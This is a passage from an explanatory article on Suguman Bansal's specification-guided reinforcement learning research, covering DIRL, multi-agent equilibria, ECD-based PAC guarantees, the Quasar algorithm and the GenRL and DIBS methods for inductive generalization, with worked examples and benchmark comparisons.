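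DIRL can train a separate neural network policy for each edge and estimate how often that policy succeeds. The best path is the one with the highest product of success probabilities. If each edge's length is the −log of its probability, this is also the shortest path, which Dijkstra's algorithm can find.

The difficulty is that a policy needs realistic starting positions for its training. A policy that leaves the top-left room should practice from the places where the robot actually enters that room, and these depend on the policy that brought it there. Trained from other positions, it may fail when the robot uses it. DIRL therefore cannot train the legs in any order it likes. It trains them during the search, always continuing from the room it can reach most reliably. With invented success rates, the search in the nine-room building could go like this:

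1. DIRL trains policies for both legs from the start. The robot reaches the bottom-right room 99% of the time and the top-left room 90% of the time, since the obstacle is on that side.
2. It continues from the bottom-right room. It collects the positions where the robot arrives and trains a policy from there to the top-right room. Because of the walls, this policy never succeeds.
3. It continues from the top-left room in the same way, and this time the policy succeeds 95% of the time.
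4. The best path to the final room now goes through the top-left room, with a success rate of 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. DIRL stops and returns the two policies for this path, with a rule for switching from one to the other.

This order also saves work. DIRL trains no edge more than once, and it skips edges that the search does not need.

The four researchers proved that the combined policy satisfies the specification with at least the probability given by the product, but they could not guarantee that it is the best possible policy. The most reliable way into a room may leave the robot in a bad position for the next leg, and Dijkstra's algorithm treats each edge's weight as independent of the path before it. DIRL also chooses one sequence of rooms, although the best plan may depend on the robot's position within a room. It must also be able to restart the simulator from any state it has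 already seen, whereas a physical robot would have to repeat the earlier legs to get there.

The researchers ran their main tests of DIRL in a building with 16 rooms, using tasks of increasing length. In each full segment, the robot had to reach a diagonally opposite room by way of one of the other two corners. They compared DIRL with an earlier SPECTRL algorithm, a method based on another temporal logic (TLTL), several methods based on reward machines, and R-AVI, which also combines planning with learning. None of these learned tasks longer than one segment. DIRL learned all the tasks, up to four segments, and the number of samples it needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

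The learning curves in the 2025 tutorial extend to about 4 million simulated steps for one segment and 17.5 million for four. Jothimurugan and colleagues also report that DIRL needed fewer than 400,000 samples for tasks where a robot arm picks up and moves a block. These comparisons are with methods available in 2021. The tasks also suited DIRL because each split neatly into short legs between known regions.

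### Several agents with conflicting goals

In *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022), Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues extended DIRL's approach from one agent to several, each with its own SPECTRL specification. They looked for a *Nash equilibrium* with high *social welfare*. A Nash equilibrium here is a set of policies in which no agent can raise its probability of success by more than a small margin ε if it changes only its own policy. They defined social welfare as the average probability of success across the agents.

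Their example is a road intersection with four cars. The black car's goal is to cross before the green and orange cars, and their goal is to cross before the black car. The blue car's goal is to get across ahead of the black one while keeping a gap of one car length between itself and the green and orange cars behind it. All four must avoid crashing. They cannot all succeed, but the other three can if the black car stays where it is. This is not an equilibrium, because the blue car leaves a gap behind it that the black car can enter to reach its own goal, and the others cannot stop it.

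For every possible group of agents, the algorithm first uses a method like DIRL's to train all the agents to cooperate so that the group's members succeed. It ranks the resulting joint policies by social welfare, then goes down the list and checks whether the threat of punishment would deter agents from deviating. For every agent, it computes how well that agent could do by deviating if all the others then did their best to make it fail. If no agent would gain more than ε, the algorithm adds these punishments to the policies and returns the result. In the intersection example, it rejects the plan in which three cars succeed and eventually returns one in which only the blue and black cars do.

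All runs have a fixed length, so the impossibility result does not apply, and the researchers could prove a PAC-style guarantee. With high probability, any joint policy the algorithm returns is an equilibrium up to ε. But the algorithm may find no equilibrium, and any it finds may not have the highest possible welfare. In their experiments, it found equilibria with high welfare, while the methods they compared it with found either none or worse ones. The approach is best suited to small problems because the number of policies to train can grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the bound on the samples for the checking phase grows with the cube of the number of states.

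### When the specification is too coarse

A formula can state the task correctly and still give the learner too little guidance. In the robot-arm experiments, the goal was to get the block to a certain place, but the SPECTRL formula also included moving close to the block, gripping it and lifting it, which is guidance on how to do the task. To train each stage, Jothimurugan and colleagues also used shaped rewards based on measures such as the distance to the next target. So DIRL does not fully separate the task from the guidance. Some of the guidance comes from how the user writes the formula, and a user who writes only "achieve block at goal" loses that help.

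Tanmay Ambadkar also sees this as a practical obstacle, writing in a 2026 thesis summary, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, that coarse or under-specified formulas often limit the usefulness of the approach. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) presents one response, a tool called AutoSpec. When learning from a SPECTRL formula has gone badly, AutoSpec uses the learner's attempts to make the formula more detailed. It can also correct labels that are too coarse, such as one that covers a whole region when only part of it is useful. Its four refinement procedures are formally sound, so the added detail does not replace the user's task with a different one.

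AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it could not refine complex specifications on which the underlying learning algorithm failed completely. It can improve a formula that already works some of the time, but if the algorithm never succeeds with a formula, the user still has to add the missing steps by hand.

DIRL trains policies for one task, so a new specification generally requires new training. Newer methods try to train agents that can follow many specifications, including ones they have never seen, and *SpecRLBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing these methods. As of April 2026, it listed high success rates and efficient behavior on unseen specifications as underexplored challenges. Agents also had trouble adapting when a specification used basic terms missing from their training, such as a new kind of location, and generalization with several agents remained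 largely unstudied. The benchmark covers a limited set of specifications, so current methods may have weaknesses that it does not reveal.

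## Georgia Tech since 2023: learning guarantees and generalization

At Georgia Tech, Bansal and her students have worked on two problems that the work at Penn left open. For tasks without a deadline, no algorithm could guarantee a good policy after a number of samples known in advance, and an agent trained for one task usually had to start training again for the next.

### What she means by trustworthy AI

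Bansal plans to reach her long-term goal of "Trustworthy AI" by simplifying how people design, develop and deploy safe and reliable systems. Her research group, BansalLab, pursues the same goal through formal methods for reinforcement learning, synthesis from specifications, and symbolic reasoning about quantities. According to her CV, one student is working on converting natural language into formal specifications and another on formalizing proofs about reinforcement learning.

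Between December 2022 and October 2023, she gave three talks called "Formal Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning: A Boon or Bane", including her SAS keynote. Her results support both answers. Specifying a task with a formula makes it precise and lets a learner split it into parts, but rules out guarantees that are possible with discounted rewards.

The impact statements in her papers make modest claims. In *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) say they aim to advance trustworthy machine learning, but they call their contributions mainly theoretical and expect no immediate effect on society. Palasamudram and colleagues say nearly the same. In *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and Bansal (2026) hope engineers will need to retrain robots less often, but warn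 that physical systems still need careful validation because real environments can differ from the assumed ones.

### Guarantees from the length of successful runs

In the two-door example, the learner cannot know how long to wait, because the right door may open with any probability, however small. Svoboda and colleagues showed that one extra number, the *expected conditional distance* (ECD), solves this problem. A policy's ECD is the average number of steps its runs take to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as 0. If a robot reaches the dock after 20 steps half of the time and otherwise never arrives, the ECD is 10, while the ordinary average time to reach the dock is infinite.

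The user gives the algorithm a limit ℓ on the ECD. The algorithm then has a PAC guarantee that, with high confidence, it finds a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best that any policy that meets the limit can achieve.

The limit means that few runs can reach the target very late. If ℓ is 100 and ε is 0.1, for example, at most 2.5% of runs can reach the target after step 4,000, because 2.5% of 4,000 is already 100. The algorithm can therefore plan for 4,000 steps and ignore the rest, which lowers the success probability by at most 0.025.

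The algorithm first builds an estimated model of the environment, starting from the initial state. It tries every action in a state many times, then moves on to any unexplored state that some policy has a reasonable chance of reaching within 6ℓ/ε steps. It skips states that are harder to reach, since they can contribute little to success. Finally, it computes a near-optimal policy for the estimated model.

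With n states and |A| actions, the number of samples grows at most like n⁶ · |A| · ℓ³/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient in theory, but for 100 states, 4 actions, ℓ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the expression equals 4 × 10²⁴. The three researchers left experiments to future work.

They also proved that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to the ECD. In their example, the agent wanders for about ℓ steps before it reaches a fork, where one action leads to the target and the other to a trap. Until it gets there, it can only guess which action is right. The ECD can be very large even in a small environment. If a robot needs 20 successful moves in a row, each with probability 1/2, and any failure sends it back to the start, it takes about 2.1 million steps on average.

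Earlier PAC algorithms needed facts about the environment, such as its smallest transition probability. A user can choose ℓ without knowing these, by deciding how long a successful run may reasonably take. But a limit that is too low can exclude the best policies, and the user cannot tell in advance whether it is too low. If the right door has a one-in-a-million chance of opening at each step, a robot that waits there forever always succeeds, but its ECD is a million. With ℓ = 1,000, the best it can do is wait about 45,000 steps and then give up, which succeeds about 4% of the time.

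*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) has since extended the ECD to games in which the players learn separately.

### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues sought an asymptotic guarantee instead of a guarantee on the number of samples. Le and colleagues had shown in 2024 that an asymptotic guarantee is possible for all of LTL, by translating formulas into long-run average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues' method works directly with reachability and needs no rewards. It also applies to LTL, because researchers already knew how to turn LTL tasks into reachability tasks.

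The method builds on a 2019 PAC algorithm by Ashok and colleagues, which needs the smallest nonzero transition probability as input. That value is unknown here, so at stage k the new algorithm assumes it is 1/2ᵏ. It also sets the allowed error in the policy's success probability, and the allowed chance of exceeding that error, to 1/2ᵏ. It then runs simulations, updates its estimated model, and outputs the best policy for that model.

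Suppose the smallest transition probability is really 0.01, and the best policy succeeds with a probability 0.001 higher than the runner-up. The proof then works like this:

1. From stage 7 on, the guess is low enough, since 1/2⁷ is about 0.008. With enough simulations, stage k now outputs a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, except with probability at most 1/2ᵏ.
2. From stage 10 on, the allowed error is smaller than 0.001. No policy lies between the best and the runner-up, so any policy within the allowed error must be optimal. Such a gap always exists because there are only finitely many memoryless policies that choose one fixed action per state.
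3. The chances of failure from stage 10 on are at most 1/1,024, 1/2,048, 1/4,096 and so on, which add up to 1/512. This sum also limits the expected number of failed stages. If infinitely many stages could fail with any positive probability, the expected number would be infinite. So with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail.

If the allowed chance of failure stayed at 1%, the sum would be infinite, and the algorithm might keep failing about once every hundred stages forever.

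This is stronger than the usual asymptotic guarantee, because every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. But the user doesn't know which stage that is, because it depends on the unknown probabilities, and in the worst case it comes very late. For an environment with 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the researchers' formula guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁵⁸, and the allowed error doesn't shrink to that size until stage 193.

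In practice, good policies came much sooner. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks, which had 7 to 27,766 states. The policies reached their final quality by a median stage of 2, and by stage 7 on the slowest benchmark, using anywhere from 55 samples to 569 million. The algorithm also computes lower and upper bounds on the best success probability, but these converge much later, so a user who waits for them to confirm the policy waits far longer than necessary. On the Dining Philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but the bounds only began to converge around stage 16.

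The experiments do not test the guarantee, because the number of simulations in the proof is "astronomically large" and the program uses a much smaller number that grows with the square of k. The benchmarks are also fairly easy in one respect, since six of the nine have a policy that always succeeds.

### End components

The algorithm must also handle end components, the parts of an environment where the agent can stay forever. Suppose a robot can drive back and forth between two cells but cannot reach the dock from either. The algorithm starts with an upper bound of 1 on the chance of success in both cells. Each cell's bound depends on the other's, so both stay at 1 however often the algorithm updates them. To avoid this, the algorithm merges each end component into a single state and gives that state the value 0 if the component has no target and no exit.

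Finding end components in large environments is a separate problem. Bansal and her former student Ramneet Singh presented INTERLEAVE, a faster symbolic algorithm for this task, at CAV in 2025.

### Quasar: learning without a model

Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm must estimate the transition probabilities, which takes memory and many samples. Chang and Bansal avoid this with Quasar, which adapts *Q-learning*, a classic method for discounted rewards. Quasar keeps a table that stores, for every state and action, an estimate of the probability of reaching the target after taking that action. Target states have the fixed value 1, and states where a run ends in failure have the value 0. All other entries start at 0.

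After each move, Quasar shifts the entry toward the best value in the next state, by 1/N of the difference on the Nth visit. If an entry is 0.5 and the fourth visit leads to a state with a best value of 0.9, the entry rises by a quarter of the 0.4 difference, to 0.6.

In ordinary Q-learning, the discount factor makes this process converge because each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Without a discount, errors may not shrink. Chang and Bansal's proof instead uses T, the largest expected number of steps from a given state until the run ends, over all policies. Suppose the error in each state is at most c · T for some number c. An exact update replaces a state's value with an average over the next states. Because the move uses one step, the average of T over those next states is at most the original state's T − 1, so the new error is at most c · (T − 1).

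If the largest T is 100, errors measured this way shrink by at least 1% per update, as they would with γ = 0.99. Real updates use one random next state instead of the average, but this noise cancels out over many visits. The algorithm doesn't need T as an input, and the policy that picks the highest entry in each state eventually becomes exactly optimal.

The proof requires T to be finite, so no end component may contain a state where the run has not ended. This excludes the two-door example, because the robot can wait forever at the door that never opens. Merging end components removes the problem but requires knowing which transitions are possible, which Quasar does not learn. Three of Chang and Bansal's nine benchmarks had such end components, which they merged before training. They call handling arbitrary environments the most pressing next step.

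Quasar's memory grows with |S| · |A|, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, while a full model can need |S|² · |A| entries. On Rabin 3, the largest benchmark, Quasar needs 45,636 table entries, while a full model could need 1.27 billion. The saving is much smaller if a program stores only the transitions that can occur, since Rabin 3 has 137,802 of them.

Chang and Bansal ran Quasar and the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues with five random seeds and a limit of 36 hours per run. They counted the samples each needed before its estimate of the best success probability stayed within 0.01 of the true value. Six of the nine benchmarks show the range:

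| Benchmark | True value | Quasar | 2026 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 1 | 5 | 28 million |
| Rabin 3 | 1 | 7 | 930 million |
| Firewire | 1 | 215 | Not reached |
| Pacman (merged) | 0.551 | 10,000 | Not reached |
| CSMA (merged) | 0.5 | 10 million | Not reached |
| Zeroconf (merged) | 0.00002 | 1 | Not reached |

These figures are for a version of Quasar that waits until a run ends and then updates its entries in reverse order, so success at the target affects every earlier step at once. The version that updates during the run was still completely wrong on Firewire after 280 million samples, because the target is 76 steps away and the information has to travel back one state at a time.

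The comparison probably overstates the gap for someone who only needs a good policy. The baseline's estimate is the midpoint between its two bounds, which converge late. Palasamudram and colleagues reported an optimal policy on IJ 3 after 55 samples, rather than 28 million.

Quasar's smallest sample counts also come from a favorable case. The first visit to an entry overwrites it completely, so one successful run can raise the estimate at the start to 1, which is the correct value on six benchmarks. In the warehouse, a single lucky trip through the narrow aisle would also make the estimate correct, but the robot would still prefer a route that crashes one time in ten. Zeroconf is not a useful test because its true value is almost the same as the starting estimate of 0. Pacman and CSMA are more informative. Quasar needed thousands to millions of samples on them but still beat the baseline.

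### From one task to a family of tasks

Bansal's other main project at Georgia Tech is *inductive generalization*, which uses patterns in a family of tasks. Suppose a robot arm has to move a tower of blocks to another place, one block at a time. Each subtask is the same as the last, except that the old tower is one block shorter and the new one is one block taller. If the arm can learn how its policy should change from one block to the next, it doesn't need separate training for every block.

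Kushwah, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) first presented this idea in a workshop paper. In *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024) developed it into a method now called GenRL, which appeared at ATVA in 2025. All tasks in a family share one SPECTRL formula and differ only in details such as goal positions.

GenRL learns a rule that turns the policy for task i into the policy for task i + 1. Each policy is a neural network, which is defined by a long list of numbers called weights. The rule computes each new weight from the old one with a polynomial:

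new weight = κ₀ + κ₁ · (old weight) + κ₂ · (old weight)² + …

Each weight has its own coefficients κ. If a weight starts at 0.5, with κ₀ = 0.1 and κ₁ = 1, and the other coefficients are 0, it becomes 0.6 for the next task, then 0.7, then 0.8. Applying the rule seven times gives a policy for task 7 without any training on that task, which researchers call *zero-shot* generalization.

Policies can also change abruptly. If the starting point moves gradually from left to right below an obstacle, the best route switches from one side of the obstacle to the other. Like DIRL, GenRL therefore splits long tasks into reach-avoid legs and learns a separate rule for each. Splitting helps when the formula contains the choice, but not when the switch happens within a single leg.

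GenRL works less well as the number of training tasks grows. It uses the current rule to generate a policy for each training task, runs all the policies, and adjusts the rule based on their combined rewards. A change that helps one task may hurt another, so the feedback becomes noisy. The method also works only with one learning algorithm, a form of random search that often fails on harder control problems.

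### DIBS: teachers first, then the rule

Subramanian and colleagues address both problems with DIBS, which separates learning the policies from learning the rule:

1. It trains a *teacher* policy for each training task, with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. It records what the teachers do in many states, leaving out states where a teacher's choice is probably unreliable.
3. It adjusts the coefficients κ until the policies generated by the rule imitate the teachers as closely as possible.

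Two networks can behave almost identically with completely different weights, in which case no simple rule could connect them. DIBS therefore penalizes each teacher for moving far from the previous teacher's weights. In a test with a simulated drone, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and 3 without it.

The main experiments used a car, a robot arm and two drone models, all simulated. A policy counted as successful if it satisfied the formula in more than 90% of 1,000 runs. The researchers added up the tasks solved across all benchmarks, averaged over ten random seeds. DIBS solved more than every other method:

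| Compared with | Training tasks solved by DIBS | Unseen tasks solved by DIBS |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | 3.02 times as many | 3.04 times as many |
| GenRL | 3.82 times as many | 6.19 times as many |
| Imitation without a rule | 3.94 times as many | The other method solved none |
| MAML | 10.83 times as many | 14.04 times as many |

VariBAD and MAML are general methods for training agents that adapt to new tasks. VariBAD came closest to DIBS overall and solved about twice as many unseen tasks as GenRL. It did slightly better than DIBS when the task had only one goal, but fell behind as the sequences of goals got longer. On tasks with a choice between routes, only GenRL and DIBS had much success. Plain imitation failed on unseen tasks, which suggests that DIBS generalizes because of the rule.

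The experiments test generalization only to tasks that lie between ones the agent has practiced, because the training tasks always include the first and last in the family. The results do not show whether an arm trained on towers of up to ten blocks could handle a tower of fifteen.

The researchers list three limitations of DIBS. It depends on good teachers, so a failure on one hard training task can damage the rule. With more training tasks, it may need larger networks, which are harder to fit. It has several settings that may need tuning for each environment. Sudden switches within a leg also remain difficult. The researchers handled one case by training teachers without the penalty, grouping them by the route they took, and fitting a separate rule to each group.

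DIBS also gives no proof that a generated policy is safe, so the user has to test it. Bansal is working on this problem. As of March 2026, her CV listed a paper under submission with Subramanian and Djordje Zikelic on using certificates to evaluate generalization, and another in preparation with S. Akshay and Gaurav Mahala on certifying reinforcement learning from logical specifications.
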